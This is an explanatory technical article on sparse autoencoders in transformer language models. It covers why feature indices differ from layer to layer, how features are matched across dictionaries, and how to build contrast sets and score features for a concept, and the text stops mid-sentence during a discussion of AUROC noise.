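# Why sparse autoencoder features differ from layer to layer, and how to trace one concept through a transformer

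## Residual streams, sparse autoencoders and feature indices

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts people can understand. These parts, called features, form a long numbered list, and only a few are active on any given piece of text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes an SAE that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which one feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts.

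A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer they study. Each SAE has its own list of features, numbered arbitrarily, so feature 1,336 at layer 18 has no special connection with feature 1,336 at layer 19. Someone who wants to know how a model handles French text from its first layer to its last has to find the relevant features again at every layer and then argue that they belong together. To judge that argument, a reader needs to know what a layer does, what an SAE takes as input, and what a feature's number refers to.

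### What passes from layer to layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector has 2,304 entries, or dimensions, in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion learned parameters, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

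Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. For every token, an attention block computes an update from the vectors of that token and the tokens before it, and this is the only step in which information moves from one token to another. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then computes a further update from each token's vector taken by itself. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

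$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The residual stream is the vector that a transformer carries for each token from layer to layer. It is a running sum, so at layer 20 it equals the token's original vector plus every update that the layers up to that point have added. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary and predicts the next token from these scores.

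Each block adds to the residual stream and never overwrites it, so whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later update cancels it. This is the main reason to hope that one can follow a concept through a model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers influence all later ones, and points out that a single block's output is typically only a small fraction of it. Replacing the whole stream with a slightly inaccurate copy therefore damages the model's predictions much more than replacing one block's output with a rather poor copy.

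### More concepts than dimensions

There is no reason to expect that a residual stream vector of 2,304 numbers can be read one number at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment about word vectors. If we apply a random invertible transformation to all the vectors and undo it in the weights that come next, the model behaves identically, but every entry has changed its meaning. The neurons inside MLP blocks look more promising because each passes through its own nonlinear function, which sets it apart from other directions. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

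Elhage and colleagues explored superposition as an explanation for this. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap a little. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, in which the presence of one concept looks like the faint presence of many others. This interference is small if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

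"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network trained to compress five input properties, some more important than others, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

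Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear what carries over from such toy models to real networks. Evidence from real language models is less direct. SAEs are based on the assumption of superposition, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that their features were much more interpretable than neurons, even after the neurons were made equally selective about when they respond. There are also counterexamples, in which a model stores something in a form other than a single direction. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, acknowledge them and still treat the hypothesis as a valuable framework. Most work with SAEs takes roughly the same position.

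### How the autoencoder works

Suppose that a residual stream vector really is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. To take it apart one needs the stock, or dictionary, and a rule that picks out the few entries at work in a given vector. An SAE supplies both with a single hidden layer:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

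Here *x* is the model's vector, the matrices *W* and offsets *b* are learned in training, and σ is an activation function that sets most of its inputs to zero. The output *f* has one entry per feature, and there are far more features than *x* has dimensions. The SAEs for Gemma 2 have from 16,384 to about a million features.

The first line is the encoder. It takes the dot product of *x* with row *i* of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds an offset and applies σ to get $f_i$, the activation of feature *i* on that token. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector from the active features. Column *i* of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of feature *i*, and the decoder multiplies it by $f_i$ before adding it to the reconstruction. If feature 7 has activation 5, the decoder adds five times column 7. The feature index is *i*, the shared position of the row, the activation and the column.

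So a feature has one set of weights, in the encoder, that detects it and another, in the decoder, that adds it to the reconstruction. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the two public sets of SAEs described below, these weights start out equal and training then changes them separately. He et al. distinguish an encoder view of a feature, based on which inputs activate it and how strongly, from a decoder view, based on the geometry of the decoder directions.

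Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Training uses no labels for concepts such as French or bridges, so the SAE's features are whatever directions keep this loss low on the vectors of one particular layer.

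The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and all three had an L0 below 300. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, so up to 35% was missing. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replaced the activations of one GPT-4 layer with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. A concept that is absent from an SAE's dictionary may therefore still be present in the model.

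### Three activation functions

SAEs differ mostly in their activation function σ. Suppose an encoder computes raw scores of 5.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −2.0 for four features. ReLU, the oldest choice, sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest, so the first three features are active. TopK keeps only the *k* largest scores, so with *k* = 2 the first two features are active. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$ and keeps a score only if it exceeds that threshold. With thresholds of 2.0, 1.5, 0.1 and 1.0, the first and third features are active, while the second is inactive even though its score is higher than the third's.

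ReLU alone leaves too many features active, so training needs an added penalty. The usual penalty, L1, is the sum of the activations. It is easy to optimise, but it penalises large activations as well as numerous ones, so it shrinks all of them towards zero. Gao and colleagues adopted TopK to remove this bias. TopK keeps only the *k* largest activations on each token, so it needs no penalty and the experimenter sets L0 directly by choosing *k*. Its drawback is that a feature can be inactive on a token merely because other features had larger activations there.

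In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) argued for a threshold. The raw score for a feature is often slightly above zero even when the thing it responds to is absent. ReLU lets these false alarms through. Training can lower the offset to suppress them, but this also understates every genuine activation. A threshold removes the false alarms and leaves genuine activations at full strength. The penalty can then be L0 itself. Because L0 is a count, it changes in jumps and gives training no slope to follow, so the researchers estimated the slope from scores close to the threshold. On three layers of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt activations at least as accurately as TopK ones at the same sparsity, and human raters found the features about equally interpretable.

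### The public sets: Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

Researchers usually attach SAEs to a layer's attention output, its MLP output, or the residual stream after both blocks have added their updates. The choice matters for tracing a concept because an SAE on the MLP output describes only what that block adds, while an SAE on the residual stream describes everything accumulated from that layer and earlier ones.

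Training sparse autoencoders for every site in every layer takes a lot of computing power and storage. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind used more than 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Most work on tracing features across layers therefore uses sets of autoencoders that have already been trained. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses both of the following sets.

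| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers); three layers of 27B | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
| Sites | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; residual stream only for 27B | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream |
| Features per SAE, every layer | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) | 32K and 128K |
| Larger SAEs | Up to about 1 million features at selected layers | None |
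| Activation function | JumpReLU | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training |

Both sets also include transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. Counting these, Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries. Gemma Scope has more than 400 in its main release, with over 30 million features, and it provides several versions for each site with different L0, which brings the total above 2,000. Identifying a Gemma Scope SAE therefore requires its site, width and L0 as well as its layer. Layer numbers start at zero.

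Gemma Scope's attention SAEs work on the attention output before a final linear step, where the vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,048 entries instead of 2,304. Their decoder directions are therefore in a different space from those of the SAEs at the other two sites, so Laptev and colleagues had to train their own attention SAEs to compare the three.

Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, a combination of SAEs and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). The older set is still particularly relevant here because Lieberum and colleagues hoped it would help with open problems including whether persistent features exist that can be matched across adjacent layers.

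### Labels, features and concepts

Most people encounter these feature sets on Neuronpedia, an open-source website that also hosts many others. It gives every feature a page with the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. The page's address consists of the model, the SAE and the feature index. Many pages also carry a short label in plain English. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the site generates these labels by showing a language model the feature's top activations and asking what the feature is about. For example, GPT-4o mini labeled feature 26,625 of the wider Llama Scope SAE on the residual stream at layer 15 as being about technical descriptions of user interfaces.

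The labels are a convenient but imperfect index to a dictionary, and they were not all produced by the same method. Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* announced new labels, written with a new method, for Gemma 2 2B at layers 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 only. Two neighbouring layers can therefore have differently worded labels simply because the labelling methods differ.

A label also makes it easy to confuse a feature with a concept, and papers use the terms differently. Elhage and colleagues use "feature" for the property that a network represents, while Lieberum and colleagues call the SAE's units "latents" to keep the two apart. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a more usable distinction. A feature is a numerical value that a network computes. In an SAE, it is the activation of one unit, and it exists only in the dictionary that contains that unit. A concept is a characteristic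 that a text may or may not have, and that a person can describe in words. For example, "is in French" is a concept, and labelled examples of French and other text can define it without reference to a model.

Features and concepts need not line up one to one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe a feature, number 556, that activates almost only on apostrophes. Removing its contribution lowered the model's prediction of the letter "s" more than any other, as one would expect after an apostrophe in English. But many apostrophes don't activate it, and they also found two more apostrophe features, one for contractions such as "I'll" and "they'll" and the other for "don't" and "won't".

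## Why one concept has a different feature index at each layer

The three apostrophe features all belong to one dictionary. A second layer has its own dictionary, which adds four more reasons why a concept has no fixed feature index. Training numbers each dictionary's features arbitrarily (relabelling), the model changes its vectors between layers (drift), two dictionaries can divide the same content differently (different cuts), and the concept may not be present at both layers (absence). Matching features between dictionaries can fully undo relabelling and partly undo drift and different cuts, but it cannot undo absence.

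### Relabelling

Swapping features 7 and 12 of a trained SAE does not change its reconstruction. The swap exchanges rows 7 and 12 of the encoder matrix, the corresponding encoder biases (and thresholds, in a JumpReLU SAE), and columns 7 and 12 of the decoder matrix. The activation that used to appear in position 7 now appears in position 12, where the decoder multiplies it by the same column as before.

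The same holds for any reordering. Let *P* be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so that multiplying a vector by *P* only reorders its entries. The reordered SAE has the weights

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = P\,W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = P\,b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,P^{-1}$$

and for every input *x* it computes

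$$f' = \sigma(P\,(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})) = P f$$

$$\hat{x}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,P^{-1} P f + b_{\text{dec}} = \hat{x}$$

*P* can move outside σ because ReLU treats every entry alike, JumpReLU does too once the thresholds have moved with their features, and TopK keeps the same *k* largest scores in any order. L0 and L1 don't depend on the order of the features either, so both terms of the training loss keep their values. Peter and Søgaard (2025) write out this identity in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* and use it to sort the features of trained SAEs by mean squared activation. They could then shrink a dictionary by keeping only the features at the top of the list.

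A dictionary of 16,384 features has 16,384! orderings, or about $10^{61{,}900}$. All are equally good, and the random initial weights determine which one a training run ends up with. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) describes this problem for autoencoders in general and proposes a training method that forces an order on the units. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) does something similar for SAEs, but on the small open model Pythia-70M, its features were more stable than those of a comparable nested SAE only up to about the 128th. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope impose no order on their features.

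### Two seeds at one layer

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether two training runs find the same features in a different order. They used a single layer, so drift between layers could not complicate the comparison. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the initial weights, was different.

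They used the Hungarian algorithm to undo any reordering. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They computed one pairing from the encoder weights and another from the decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

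Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature assigned as its match, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, was active on characters inside longer, often non-English words.

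So changing the seed changes which features the SAE learns, not just their order. Paulo and Belrose attributed this to the loss function's many local optima, and concluded that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They adapted a sparse coding theorem to show that two TopK SAEs must learn the same features, up to order and scale, if both reconstruct sufficiently varied data perfectly and no two sparse combinations of features produce the same vector. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, but the matched features of two TopK runs on language model activations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. A large minority of the matches could still be poor with that average, so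 this result is closer to Paulo and Belrose's than it looks.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 to see which features reappear when the random seed changes. On average, a feature had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other runs, but 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable features to about 8%, where it levelled off. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but at similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

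Together, the unstable features filled much the same region of the vector space from seed to seed, which suggests that each run often picks a different set of directions to cover that region. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction, and that features with a match at the next layer are mostly stable. This helps with tracing a concept, provided that its features are stable.

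DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope from the same random seed. SAEs of the same shape at different layers may therefore have started from the same weights, which would make their features easier to match than those of independently initialised SAEs. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced in *Mechanistic Permutability* to match Gemma Scope features across layers. But a shared seed doesn't preserve the numbering. When Balagansky and colleagues compared features with the same index at different layers, the error was high.

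### Drift

A concept's direction can change from layer to layer, even though the residual stream is a running sum. Later layers respond to the concept, and what they add becomes part of how the model represents it.

Suppose a concept enters the residual stream at layer 5 as 10 units along some direction. Each of the next three layers responds by adding 6 units in a new direction, perpendicular to all earlier ones. At layer 8 the original 10 units are still there, but they now always come with the three additions, and an SAE can keep its L0 down by using a single feature for the whole sum. The cosine between this sum and the original direction is 0.86 at layer 6, 0.76 at layer 7 and 0.69 at layer 8. Between neighbouring layers it never drops below 0.85. If features must have a cosine of at least 0.7 to match, every neighbouring pair matches, but layers 5 and 8 do not.

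Real models behave somewhat like this. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a single dictionary that covers several layers, and found that a feature's direction drifts substantially even across layers where the feature remains strong (*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, 2024). They also compared the vectors entering an MLP block with those leaving it, and concluded that the block seems to preserve the meaning of many features but change their direction.

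Activation scales also differ between layers. In Gemma 2, Balagansky and colleagues found that residual stream vectors get longer with depth and that the SAEs' JumpReLU thresholds rise with them, so an activation of 20 can be strong at one layer and weak at another. Even if the dictionaries were sorted so that the feature for French text was number 1 at every layer, it would still have a different direction and scale at each.

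### Different cuts

Two SAEs can also divide the same content into different features because they differ in size or L0, or simply because they started from different weights. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) documents two well-known patterns of this in Gemma Scope, using the first letter of a word as a simple test concept.

In feature splitting, one dictionary has a single feature where another has several narrower ones. In the 16K SAE at layer 0 with an L0 of 105, Chanin and colleagues found that feature 7,112 is active on tokens that start with a lowercase *l* and feature 7,657 on tokens that start with a capital *L*. Splitting is fairly harmless as long as one finds all the narrower features.

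Feature absorption is harder to notice. In the 16K SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, feature 6,510 appears to detect words beginning with S, and it is active on most of them but not on "short". Feature 1,085 is active on "short" and its variants, and its decoder direction contains a small "starts with S" component. Chanin and colleagues measured this component with a probe, a linear classifier trained on the layer's activations to detect a concept. The cosine similarity between feature 1,085's decoder direction and the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the value for feature 6,510. But feature 1,085's activation on "short" was about five times feature 6,510's typical activation, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

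Chanin and colleagues then prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated features one at a time, removing each one's contribution. Ablating feature 1,085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the probe's direction from the feature before ablating it, the effect disappeared. In this dictionary, feature 1,085 therefore carried the information that "short" begins with S.

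This happens because of the sparsity term. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with a separate feature for each property needs two active features on this token. If the "short" feature includes the S direction, one is enough, and the reconstruction is just as good. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy setting with four artificial properties in 50 dimensions. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one property occurred only together with another, the SAE learned a feature for the general property that switched off whenever the specific one was present. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested.

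L0 affects how an SAE divides concepts into features. As L0 increased, the first-letter features missed fewer words but gave more false alarms. The cleanest ones came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25, so no single L0 is best for following a concept through the whole model. However, differences in L0 between layers can make features harder to match. Balagansky and colleagues found almost no matched features with the same meaning before layer 10, and attributed this mainly to differences in L0 among the early SAEs.

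Some content has no natural number of features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on points on a circle. Each SAE divided the circle into arcs, one per feature, so the larger SAEs used narrower arcs. If a model represents something as a circle, dictionaries of different sizes will divide it into different features, and neither set will be wrong. It isn't clear how often this happens in practice, because larger SAEs soon stopped adding arcs when the researchers let the points vary in their distance from the centre.

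### Absence

A concept may not be represented at every layer. A word's spelling may be available from the first layer, but whether a sentence is sarcastic depends on several words, so there is no sarcasm feature until the model has combined them. In later layers, the model may stop using a concept, or other updates may cancel it.

Lindsey and colleagues found that most crosscoder features are strongest at one layer and fade in both directions, sometimes gradually and sometimes abruptly. They also describe a feature that appears only after an MLP block and is active on words that indicate uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". The block computes it from features that are each active on specific words of this kind in specific contexts, so a search before the block would find only those narrower features.

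A failed search can also mean that the dictionary lacks a feature for a concept the model does represent, since a feature learned with one training seed may be missing with another. Telling this apart from a concept the model doesn't represent requires a test that doesn't use the dictionary, such as a probe trained directly on the activations.

### What matching can and cannot repair

Matching easily undoes relabelling. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, reordered and rescaled the features in copies of trained SAEs, and the Hungarian algorithm recovered the original order every time. Li's SAEs were trained on vision encoders, which turn images into vectors, but the algebra above doesn't depend on the type of model.

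Matching features by direction works as long as the concept's direction drifts little from one dictionary to the next. It is therefore better suited to short steps between neighbouring layers, although small errors can add up over a long chain. Comparing activations instead avoids the problem but requires running the model on a lot of text.

If the SAEs at two layers divide a concept differently, one-to-one pairing can't match one feature at layer 10 to two features at layer 11. Matching groups of features should help, but perhaps less than expected. When Li allowed up to eight features from the second SAE to replace one feature of the first, the number of successful replacements in one setting rose from 1,790 to 1,795 out of 2,560. Using a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features raised it to 1,852. These SAEs were the same size and differed only in their seeds, so groups may be more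 useful between SAEs of different sizes.

One-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, even a feature with no counterpart in the other SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from two SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, one trained on 5 million tokens and the other on 500 million. The algorithm paired a feature for medical words with a feature for mathematical expressions and code, whether it compared encoder or decoder weights. In another comparison, with SAEs of a different type, the two sets of weights gave the same partner for 67% of features, but only 2% also had cosines above 0.7. A cosine cutoff removes most of the bad pairs, but it can't show whether an unmatched feature is absent from the other SAE or has changed too much to pass the cutoff.

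### Three meanings of "the same feature"

All of this assumes that we know what it means for two features in different dictionaries to be the same, but there are at least three definitions.

| Meaning | Usual test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Cosine between the decoder directions | Which inputs activate each feature |
| Same inputs | Similarity of the two features' activations on the same text | What later layers do with each feature |
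| Same effect | Change in the model's output when each feature is ablated | Effects on texts and outputs outside the test |

If the SAE at layer 4 had a single clean feature for words beginning with S, including "short", the matching feature at layer 3 would depend on how we compare them. Feature 6,510 is the match by direction, because it is much more closely aligned with the probe than feature 1,085. It is also the match by activations on a long list of words, although it doesn't activate on "short". On a text full of the word "short", the match by activations is 1,085 instead. Feature 1,085 also provides the information that "short" begins with S, even though it has a different direction and is inactive on almost every other word that begins with S.

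Features can also share a direction but respond to different inputs. Li made another set of copies in which every feature kept its decoder direction but received the encoder row of a different feature. Each copied feature had a cosine of exactly 1 with its original but responded to different parts of the images. Li ablated 640 of these copied features and their originals, and the two ablations never had the same effect on the model's output. Conversely, a feature can be active on the same inputs at two layers but point in different directions, which Lindsey and colleagues call drift.

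Li also gives a formula that combines direction and inputs. For two features at the same layer, the difference between what they add to the vectors, relative to the size of the first feature's contribution, is

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two identical features have an error of 0. Li counts two features as equivalent if the error is at most 0.25, and this is a stricter requirement than it may seem. With equal strengths, a direction cosine of 0.95 and an activation cosine of 0.9, the error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.29, which is too high.

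Li then compared the effects of ablations on the final output, using the same limit of 0.25. Across three settings with SAEs trained from different seeds, 12%, 41% and 70% of the matched pairs passed. In the worst setting, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder cosines that both exceeded 0.7, the usual cutoff in work on seeds, but 208 of them failed. The cutoff therefore did not guarantee a similar effect. The formula predicted the outcome correctly for about 99% of pairs. In at least one of the exceptions, the two features made nearly the same contribution at their own layer (an error of 0.18) but changed the output differently (0.45), and this result held on images that Li had not used before.

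All three tests are harder to apply between layers. Drift lowers the cosine even when a feature keeps its meaning. Ablations at different layers are also not quite comparable, because an ablation at layer 10 leaves the model more layers in which to use or recompute the concept than one at layer 20. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) describes a partial workaround. It replaces a feature at one layer with its match from another, instead of ablating both, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

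## Defining the concept and testing which features detect it

Features at two layers belong to different dictionaries, so comparing them requires a reference point outside both. A set of labelled texts provides one, because the texts stay the same while the layer, the SAE and the feature index change. Later claims that a concept appears at some depth, or passes from one feature to another, are only as reliable as these texts and the scores computed from them.

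### Building the contrast set

The first step is to define the concept precisely enough that two people would label a doubtful text the same way. For "is in French", the definition has to specify whether an English sentence that quotes a French proverb counts. The next step is to build a contrast set, a collection of texts with and without the concept, matched on every other property that could reveal the label. If the French texts come from novels and the English ones from news reports, a feature for dialogue will look like a feature for French.

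Translating each text keeps the topic the same in both languages, but a feature that only detects accented letters would still score well. Some of the English texts should therefore contain words like "café" and "déjà vu", and some of the French texts should have no accents. The two texts in a pair should also have about the same number of tokens, since a longer text gives a feature more chances to be active.

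Abstract concepts are harder to match by hand. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built large contrast sets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used 30,000 short passages from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new texts from each, one with the concept and one without. For ambition, one template produced a speaker who aims "to reach a million followers this year" and another who only needs the followers to see something. GPT-4o sometimes failed to include or leave out the concept as intended, so the researchers relabelled every text with a second prompt, which they refined until its labels matched more than 90% of at least 360 hand-assigned ones. They kept only pairs whose two texts received opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept. They acknowledge that subtle patterns may still reveal the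 labels because a single model wrote everything, and that students did the hand labelling, sometimes on quite subjective cases.

Existing datasets have shortcuts too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) collects 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, one of which asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A feature active mainly on punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82 on it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Wrong labels can instead make a good feature score too low. On a well-known set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for ungrammatical text reached only 0.76, but many of its apparent false alarms really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of that dataset's labels.

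The finished pairs go into three separate groups, one for choosing features and training probes, one for choosing settings such as a threshold, and one for the final score. Abdelwahab and colleagues used 70%, 10% and 20% of their texts for these. Both texts in a pair belong in the same group, and so do near-copies. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes removing all duplicate texts in its probing experiments, including test texts that also occur in the training data.

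### Which tokens to read

A feature has an activation on every token, but the contrast set has one label per text. The usual ways to get one number per text are to take the last token's activation, the average over all tokens, or the maximum. Suppose a feature has activations of 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0 on a five-token text with the concept, and 2 on every token of a five-token text without it. The maximum ranks the two texts correctly (9 against 2), but the average (1.8 against 2) and the last token (0 against 2) rank them in the wrong order.

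The choice between the last token and an average can even change the depth at which a concept seems to appear. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes for ambition on Llama-3-8B's embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer. Each depends only on its own token, so a probe on the last one did little better than chance. A probe on the average of all the embeddings was 87% accurate, because the average combines information from every word, and in a text of a few sentences the words alone are strong evidence of ambition. A trace based on averages would therefore show the concept before the model had computed anything.

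This shortcut failed on longer texts. The researchers generated 50 stories of 32 sentences, with the concept occurring in only two sentences of each. At layer 13, the output of a probe on each word's own vector rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell afterwards. A probe on the running average showed no such pattern, because the many unrelated words diluted the few relevant ones.

For concepts that occupy a small part of a text, the maximum is often the better choice. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, scored each token of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct with linear classifiers and compared ways of combining the scores. They chose the layer and threshold for each concept on validation data. These are their results on three text datasets, as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that takes both misses and false alarms into account:

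| Dataset | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Taking the maximum works well because most tokens in a relevant passage don't stand out from tokens elsewhere. In one of the image datasets that Goldberg and colleagues used, even at the best layers only about 40% of the patches belonging to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of the patches outside it. But they found that SAE features gained less from relying on the most extreme activations, and *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that across 35 classification tasks, averaging SAE features worked slightly better than taking the maximum. The best rule depends on the concept. The average suits French, which affects nearly every token of a French text, while the maximum suits a bridge that is mentioned only once.

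We should also exclude the special token that many models put at the start of every input before taking the maximum, because some features are extremely active on it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature at layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B that has an activation of 245 on this token, although its label is about the word "this". If we include the token, such a feature has the same maximum on every text and looks useless for detecting any concept.

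### Scoring every feature

With one number per text, we can measure how well a feature separates the two groups. AUROC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = t_j]\right)$$

Here $s_i$ and $t_j$ are the feature's scores on the $n_+$ texts with the concept and the $n_-$ texts without it, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Ties are common because an SAE feature is inactive on most texts. AUROC needs no threshold, but F1 does. Once we have chosen a threshold, precision *P* is the share of texts above it that have the concept, recall *R* is the share of texts with the concept that lie above it, and

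$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The standardised difference of means, *d*, measures the gap between the two groups' average scores in units of their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s} - \bar{t}}{\text{sd}_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Kantamneni and colleagues rank features by the absolute difference of means without dividing by the spread. This is simpler, but it favours features whose activations are generally large.

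The same feature can score well on one measure and poorly on another. A feature that is active on half of the French texts and on no English text has perfect precision, but a recall of only 0.5, an F1 of 0.67 and an AUROC of 0.75. Despite the modest scores, it may be one of several features into which the dictionary splits the concept. An AUROC close to 0 is also informative, because it means the feature tends to be more active when the concept is absent. In a dataset that asks whether a historical figure was male, the best single feature in Kantamneni and colleagues' search had a label about references to female individuals.

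Ranking a whole dictionary takes four steps:

1. Run the texts for choosing features through the model and compute the SAE's activations at one layer.
2. Reduce them to a table with one row per text and one column per feature.
3. Compute the AUROC of every column and sort the features by its distance from 0.5.
4. Recompute the scores of the top few features on the texts held back for this purpose, without changing the token rule or any threshold.

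Without the last step, the winner's score is too high, because the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose that none of the 16,384 features in a dictionary has anything to do with the concept, and that we have 50 texts of each kind. If there are no ties, the AUROC of a useless feature varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

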